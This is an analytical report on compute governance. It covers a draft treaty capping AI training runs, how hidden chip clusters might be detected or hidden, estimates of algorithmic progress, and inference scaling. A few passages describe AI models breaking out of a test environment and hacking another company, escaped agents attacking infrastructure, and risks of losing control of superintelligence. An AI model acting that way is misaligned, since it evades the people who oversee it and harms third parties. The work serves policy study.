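A state or company that trained a model in secret could escape both reporting requirements and customer checks. Fear of such a project could also keep an open race going, even if every government would prefer that everyone stop.

An international cap would ban the largest training runs everywhere and let each side check that the other was complying. In the race model described earlier, a cap that everyone trusted would let a leader take more care than its lead alone allows, because no rival could overtake it by taking less care.

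### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group, wrote the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Their agreement would halt progress toward it, potentially for decades.

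The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and one five-hundredth of the largest known run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

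Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a site declared to the coalition. Members would have 120 days to declare these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but under continuous monitoring. If inspectors couldn't confirm what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

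Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Members could usually sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese consent, because a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could supply itself for years. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts international nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

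Finally, members of the agreement would ban or control research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training outside monitored sites and on better AI chips, because such advances could undermine the limit on training. Research for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

### How large a hidden stock matters

The limit of 16 H100s is based on their speed. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table gives the times for other clusters and the dates by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered them. Its last column assumes the same speed for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known training run.

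| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 16 years |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | 160 years |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | 16,000 years |

Authorities would have to find each cluster of 1,000 chips or fewer at about the time it could first break the cap. The timetable for the smallest clusters is also much slower than the one in the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to declare everything above the limit.

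A hundred hidden chips could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP in four months, but the resulting model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose that cap because they thought it left a safety margin with 2025 algorithms. Matching the largest training run of 2026 would take tens of thousands of chips, a number that will fall as algorithms improve.

Even so, inspectors would have to be very thorough. If they accounted for 99% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, the remaining 160,000 could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Smuggled chips make the count harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 have been smuggled into China, more than six times as many as a two-month run of that size would need, though many are probably in commercial data centers that inspectors could find.

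### How a hidden project might be noticed

Power use could reveal a large hidden site, as it does an open one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100s, where the chips alone draw about 7 megawatts. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. A state could disguise a data center as an aluminum smelter, which also needs heavy power lines, so they suggest inspectors might visit every smelter.

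These estimates are judgments rather than test results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Each false alarm could waste one of the 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites that the draft treaty allows in each country per year. Small training runs might go unnoticed. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

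Purchases could also expose a hidden project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that covert projects are expensive and might leave a trail of payments, and estimates that financial monitoring could be ready in less than a year.

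A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If dozens of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign agencies might notice. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A state could make recruitment harder to notice by relying on researchers who already do classified work.

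Several weak clues can together make a hidden project likely to be detected. Suppose that power use, purchases, staff and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a project before it finished. If those chances were independent, the project would escape detection 13% of the time (0.6^4). But they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that controls the grid operator, the customs office and the press can suppress several clues at once.

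For that reason, a company's secret cluster is much easier to find than a state's. The authorities can demand a company's sales records, search its buildings and pose as chip dealers. If the government itself runs the project, other countries have to rely on satellites, spies and inspections. A serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the unanimous consent of the coalition's Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but other countries still wouldn't know what was in the building.

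### Why the option may expire

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett is one of the draft treaty's authors, so this is not an independent assessment of it. The analysis describes fifteen pathways in four groups:

| Group | Examples | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in governing hardware | Untracked chips, new chip factories, defeated monitoring | Two difficult, one reversible |
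| Weaker training thresholds | Better algorithms, training across small sites | Two almost impossible, two difficult |
| Dangerous models | A model that someone trains, releases or lets run on its own | All three almost impossible |
| Loss of political support | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, states that refuse inspections | Two difficult, three reversible |

The pathways can reinforce one another. For example, untracked chips do more harm if better algorithms let each chip accomplish more.

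The dangerous-model group is the hardest to reverse because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty could run one of these models.

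Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't restore trust. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that none remains. So governments would have to monitor how even small clusters are used, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring the sites that can train a large model. A cap therefore works best if it takes effect before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run.

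That moment may be close or already past. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. By July 2026, OpenAI's models could break out of a test environment and hack another company. This makes it harder to defend the assumption that existing models are safe to run, though it doesn't show that they could build a superintelligence.

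Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument alone could justify a halt at almost any time. It is a better argument for less drastic preparations, which are what Barnett proposes: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use and sharing information between governments.

### Objections to a cap

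Many doubts concern enforcement. The draft treaty would let members sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, attack facilities working toward superintelligence, and all members would agree in advance not to retaliate. The proposal cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, kept its programme despite sanctions.

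Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to punish others. That is plausible for sanctions, but much less so for attacking a data center in China or the United States, which could start a nuclear war. In practice, the main penalty for either country would be that the other resumed training. This could deter a government that feared losing control of AI, but not one that thought it could win the race. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, letting each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave it out of their draft.

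A cap would also concentrate power. The United States and China could each veto changes to the limits, and officials would track researchers as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that it would be worse to risk perhaps one to ten people controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence fairly soon. If superintelligence is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring for years without avoiding much danger.

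A cap could sacrifice large benefits. The coalition could approve bigger runs for medicine or self-driving cars, but new general-purpose models would have to use less than a third of the compute that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The United States would give up its lead, and investors who expected continued progress would lose money. A halt might even delay safety work, if more capable AI could help with it. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak or untrustworthy to solve the safety problem, and stronger ones would create the danger that safety work is meant to prevent.

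They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite as precedents American rules that treat some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. The second precedent is discouraging because the government failed to contain the RSA algorithm. AI research may be even harder to police. A few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed, and tracking human researchers would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves.

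A cap could start a race in secret, which is perhaps the most awkward objection to it. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Work now done at companies, where regulators and journalists can learn something about it, could move to military sites. A secret project would have no paying customers and probably far fewer chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would be about a seventeenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if every law-abiding laboratory were at a standstill, even that project could take the lead. A cap would therefore slow the fastest development but increase the reward for cheating, so its value depends on finding a violator within months.

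### Smaller steps and the talks of 2026

Governments could start by exchanging information. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path in which the United States and China would notify each other before large training runs, long before they agreed on a cap. Once a year, they would confidentially disclose the purpose and abilities of their most consequential systems, and the locations and capacities of their data centers. They would not share model weights or algorithms.

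The lists would help to find a secret project even though neither country would declare one. Intelligence agencies could compare the lists with satellite images and purchase records, and an undeclared site would stand out. Each side could also learn how honest the other was before it gave up any training.

An agreement could also leave the size of training runs unlimited and regulate how developers train models. That would preserve more of AI's benefits, but checking compliance could require secure chips like those Aarne and Petrie propose, which nobody has built yet. A cap depends less on such chips, because inspectors can see whether a machine is switched off.

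American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI risks but are far from negotiating a cap. Their last formal dialogue before this year was in May 2024, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, and led to an agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits.

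If escaped American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, for example, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says the channel's value will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. In the same article, Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

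Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

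Nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to disclose a training run or a data center. Disclosing the locations of the largest sites would be a fairly easy first step, since Epoch AI already tracks many of them.

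## How better algorithms lower the compute barrier

The safety margin in the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP shrinks every year as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. People usually call all of these reductions algorithmic progress, although some come from better data rather than better network designs and training methods.

### How long a gap in compute lasts

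Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes C operations today, and that an actor can afford only B. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will be C/g^t after t years. The actor can train the model once that figure has fallen to B, which happens after

t = log(C/B) ÷ log(g) years

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a task by a factor of 3 each year, an actor that now has a hundredth of the compute it needs would wait about 4.2 years. The wait would be 2 years if the yearly factor were 10, and about 1.1 years if it were 60.

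Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, it grows much more slowly than the gap as controls tighten. Cutting the actor's compute by another factor of ten adds 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, one year at 10×, and less than seven months at 60×. An actor that keeps acquiring chips waits less. If it doubles its compute every year, 2g replaces g in the formula, and the three waits for a hundredfold gap fall to 2.6, 1.5 and 1.0 years.

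The formula assumes that new methods reach the actor promptly and help small training runs as much as large ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the value of g is a larger source of uncertainty.

### Why estimates run from 3× to 60×

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly 3× a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of this and later work for Epoch AI, Ho gives a 95% range of 1.5× to 64× for the 2024 estimate.

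The 2024 method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. If laboratories with more compute also tend to have better or worse algorithms, the method attributes some of the effect to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The estimate also covers only pre-training. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, brought a further gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, but they use more compute each time they run.

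Historical data can't easily show which inventions produced the gains. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues therefore trained small models with modern components removed and measured how much more compute they needed. The 2024 paper implied a total gain of about 22,000× over roughly a decade, but the tested components accounted for less than 10×, and the total stayed below 100× even after adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes.

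Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the size of the training run. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an older design called the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a more demanding level, it needed 29 times as much. Better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data it trains on also gives a larger gain in large runs. When extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the combined gain from all the changes was 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The switch to the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the exact figures are very uncertain, because those compute levels are at least ten thousand times higher than in the experiments.

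Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, which may matter more than new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest methods 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency by about 1.6× a year, less than multiplying those two figures would suggest. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also found about 1.6× a year, with data and model size held fixed. Such experiments leave out gains that appear only in large runs, as well as gains from reinforcement learning and artificial training data, so their estimates are better read as a lower limit.

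Studies of recent commercial models give higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares its training methods. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave such different values of k that the plausible range runs from 1× to 50×. When the researchers followed the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones, the central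 estimate rose to 9×.

The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, measured how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. As one check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

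This method measures how fast other developers catch up after one reaches a given level. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because a developer can distill the stronger model. Scher counts that as progress, whereas Ho and Denain's team excluded distilled models from their main estimate. The results are also sensitive to whether the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, though nobody had discovered a radically better algorithm in that week. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and Scher's overall judgment was 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

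*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. The study covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and separates the effect of compute on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. From the earliest of these models to the latest, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, or about 3.5× a year.

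The results for small models were very different. The compute needed to reach a low score on the same test fell 50-fold among major developers in little more than two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included smaller developers. Those falls correspond to at least 6× and 40× a year. One dataset can therefore produce most of the published range, depending on whether one measures how the whole industry improves or how little compute someone needs to reach an old level.

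| Estimate | Evidence | Gains it counts | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | Training methods and public data | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | Mostly network design and training methods | 2.1× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Techniques shared by all developers | About 3.5× |
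| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training, without distillation | 6× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | Everything, including distillation | 16–60× |

The catch-up rate matters most for compute governance when the worry is that more actors will gain a capability already known to be dangerous. In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. That is a reasonable middle value, though it might be somewhat high for real tasks, because developers often train their models to do well on the benchmarks behind such estimates.

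### Cheaper answers are a different matter

Another widely quoted figure is about the cost of running a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

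This figure shouldn't replace g in the delay formula because it leaves out the cost of training and includes the effects of cheaper chips and changes in companies' pricing. Prices fall 75× a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a smaller fall, of 5–10× a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3× a year to algorithms. That is similar to the 2024 estimate for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the two numbers describe different things. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. The price of running a model matters to an attacker who already has access to one, but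 it doesn't determine how many chips a secret training project needs.

### Access for followers, performance for leaders

Better algorithms let more actors reach a given capability, and they also let leaders reach greater capability with the same compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect.

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues can show both effects at once. Suppose a follower has equally good software but a hundredth of the leader's compute, which puts it 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units, behind. Even if its compute never grows, better software raises its capability by about 0.3 units a year, so the access effect lets it match the leader's current model after 2.6 years. But leading models have improved by 0.55 units a year, because their developers have added compute as well as improving their software. If that continues, the leader will be 1.4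 units ahead by then, nearly twice the original gap.

If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, the gap stays at 0.77 units, or about 17 months of progress. The top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by the same calculation puts them ten months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimated a lead of 13 months before accounting for distillation.

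Followers may not get the full benefit of each improvement. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a gain of perhaps 20× from a decade of algorithmic progress, less than the 32× that hardware would have gained at the pace of Moore's law. This seems to contradict the finding that small models became cheaper so quickly, probably because the experiments left out distillation and most improvements in data, which especially help small models. Epoch AI describes an early example of distillation in which a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

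A small actor's progress may therefore depend on whether it can learn from a stronger model. If leading companies keep their best models and methods private, the access effect will be weaker. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the typical small developer. But they also found 40-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same company, so even a firm that knows an efficient method doesn't, or can't, always use it.

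### Whether AI researchers will raise g

All these estimates come from a period when humans did most of the research. If AI systems can improve training methods, g could rise, and the better methods would produce AI systems that are better at research.

Economic models of this feedback represent the return on research as r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI researchers can in principle make progress faster and faster without more hardware, while below 1 the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and many assume that efficiency has improved by 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, the same research has achieved more, so r should be several times higher and runaway progress more likely.

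However, if many gains depended on larger training runs, these models count progress that compute made possible as the work of researchers. AI researchers might then need more chips to sustain progress, however many ideas they had. Ho leaned towards this view in February 2026, though he still gave about a 15% chance to gains as extreme as 100,000-fold in a year.

Compute isn't the only possible bottleneck. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Patel and Han mention that much data work consists of training small models on different datasets to see which does best, and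 that AI systems could run those tests automatically, which could speed up the work.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already helping. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex added code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. More code doesn't necessarily make training more efficient, so this is weak evidence about g.

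If AI researchers raised g from 10× to 100× a year, the wait for an actor with a hundredth of the necessary compute would fall from two years to one. The leading laboratories would probably benefit first, since they have the strongest AI researchers and the most chips for experiments. Their lead could grow quickly until the new methods leaked or others rediscovered them.

Compute controls may also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Developers with few chips might not recognise its value, or might be unable to benefit from it. This effect would strengthen a strict cap on training more than it would strengthen export controls, because under export controls American laboratories can keep making discoveries that others later copy.

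### A fixed danger, a moving lead and a falling cap

Limits on compute can only delay access to a fixed level of danger. The table shows how long it would be before three smaller clusters could train a model as capable as one that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. The first cluster is small enough for a private group, and the second is about the size of the limit in the November rule on remote access.

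| Cluster and length of run | FLOP available | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× | Wait at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s for four weeks | 10^23 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 750 H100s for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 7,500 H100s for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so part of each wait is already over. At 10× a year, the largest of these clusters could have matched it by November 2026. Even that may be too generous to the controls, because OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well a month after Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. On the other hand, a small group without expert staff would probably take longer than the table suggests. None of these waits applies to an actor who downloads or copies an existing model.

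A lead in the race between states can last much longer. Export controls can keep slowing Chinese developers relative to American ones even after both have passed a capability level that once seemed dangerous, unless the Chinese developers have better methods or learn a great deal from American models.

Because better algorithms get more performance from the same compute (the performance effect), the leading known laboratories have a reason to use any compute they save to train a more capable model. Their training runs are therefore unlikely to fall below the legal thresholds as algorithms improve.

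A cap on secret training has no such advantage. To keep the same margin of safety, the coalition would have to lower the cap as fast as the compute requirement fell. After three years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 if g were 3, and to 10^21 if g were 10. A single H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed could exceed the lower cap in 12 days. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, the cap would drop below 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could exceed in under an hour and a half. That rate is unlikely to last three years, especially for very small runs, but the calculation shows how briefly a cap might remain useful.

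As the cap fell, inspectors would also have to register smaller clusters. Barnett warns that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the draft treaty's restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress from 10× to 3× a year, a hundredfold margin would last about four years instead of two.

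## How spending more compute at run time changes the picture

A trained model often does better if it spends more compute on each task, for example by reasoning at greater length, trying several answers or working for hours as an agent. Researchers call this inference scaling. The delays described in the last section don't account for it, because they are based on the assumption that training fixes what a model can do.

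Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes two ways to use more compute at run time. In inference-at-deployment, a released model uses the extra compute to serve its users. In inference-during-training, a developer runs models to improve the next one, for example by having them write training data or attempt problems in reinforcement learning. Training thresholds can count inference-during-training but not inference-at-deployment, because it happens after the counting stops.

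### A small model that thinks for longer

Ord gives a rule of thumb for inference-at-deployment, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual compute for a task. That is four extra orders of magnitude, so the model should perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 10^26.8 FLOP. The 0.7 is approximate because Ord bases it on research in which ten times more inference was worth between three and ten times more pre-training. With that range, the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

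By this formula, the same model needs about 27 times the usual inference to match one at the European threshold of 10^25, and about 720 times to match one at the American thresholds of 10^26. The draft treaty's cap is also 10^24, so the formula predicts that a model that complied with it could slightly outperform one with Grok 4's training compute by using 10,000 times the usual inference. If algorithms improve 10× a year, that much extra inference is worth nearly three years of progress.

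The extra compute is practical for a few tasks but not for every task. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a thousand-token answer. Ten thousand times as much is 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the model's training compute. Doing the same for a billion questions would take more than 200 times its training compute.

Ord also says that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. He adds that the gains tend to level off, and that getting past that point can take considerable research. A GPT-4-level model from 2023 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more compute. But developers have been raising the point where gains level off quickly, and OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as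 o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time.

### What larger budgets have bought

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured these gains by giving models larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* rates a model's cybersecurity ability by how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for the model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

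According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same amount, so the last few successes on hard tasks can still be expensive.

The gains are much less even outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with budgets larger than evaluators normally allow:

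| Test | Usual maximum, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

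The usual budgets in the software tests were already large, so those results don't show that extra inference is useless for programming. HealthBench is a clearer example of a limit, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

The measured gains in mathematics and expert knowledge may overstate the gains in ordinary use, because the models could submit many answers and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 when they didn't. Someone who couldn't recognise the right answer would gain even less. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

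Newer models generally scored higher with large run-time compute budgets and solved harder tasks. Gains from run-time compute therefore add to gains from training, and tests with small budgets may increasingly underestimate what the best models can do.

Some of this extra compute goes to larger tasks rather than to inference scaling in the strict sense. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that longer tasks take people more work too, and proposes measuring an AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost. By that standard, a $10 run on a task that would take an expert many hours is still very cheap. Ord had suggested that the first AI systems to match humans might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they spread. In cybersecurity, that seems unlikely to give researchers much time.

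### Where laboratories spend their compute

Ord's argument began from reports that training larger models had stopped producing worthwhile gains. For a while, OpenAI's releases seemed to confirm this. Each main GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 used roughly a tenth of that pre-training compute.

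Growth then seems to have resumed. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" each took about 10^27 FLOP to train, twice as much as Grok 4. The estimate assumes a company used about 300 megawatts of chips for three months. Neither company has confirmed it, but if it is roughly right, leading developers are scaling up training and inference together.

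A larger share of training compute now goes to reinforcement learning. Ord's revised *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites an account that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) attributes major recent gains to the growth of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning improves models partly by teaching them to use long chains of reasoning, which users then have to pay for. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports that this training raised a model's score on difficult mathematics problems by 34 percentage points. Six of those points came without extra inference, while the other 28 required reasoning up to 30 times as long.

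Ord goes further in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, arguing that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. The figure comes largely from an OpenAI chart in which 100 times more inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that a newer training method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. Ord's figure is therefore a weak basis for forecasts, though Ord and Epoch AI agree that the gains come largely through longer reasoning.

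Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if final runs still took a tenth of research compute, they accounted for about 5% of the company's total.

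Some inference now helps to build the next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A count of the operations that train the next model would leave out most of these agents' work.

Ord also considers a more dramatic use of inference during training, in which a developer improves a model's answers with extra inference, trains a new model to give equally good answers without it, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and after training it played at a professional level even without searching ahead. If the method worked as well for language models, a laboratory could make rapid progress before outsiders saw any result. By October 2025, no laboratory had visibly succeeded, which Ord considered a reason for caution.

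### Weaker thresholds, more valuable chips

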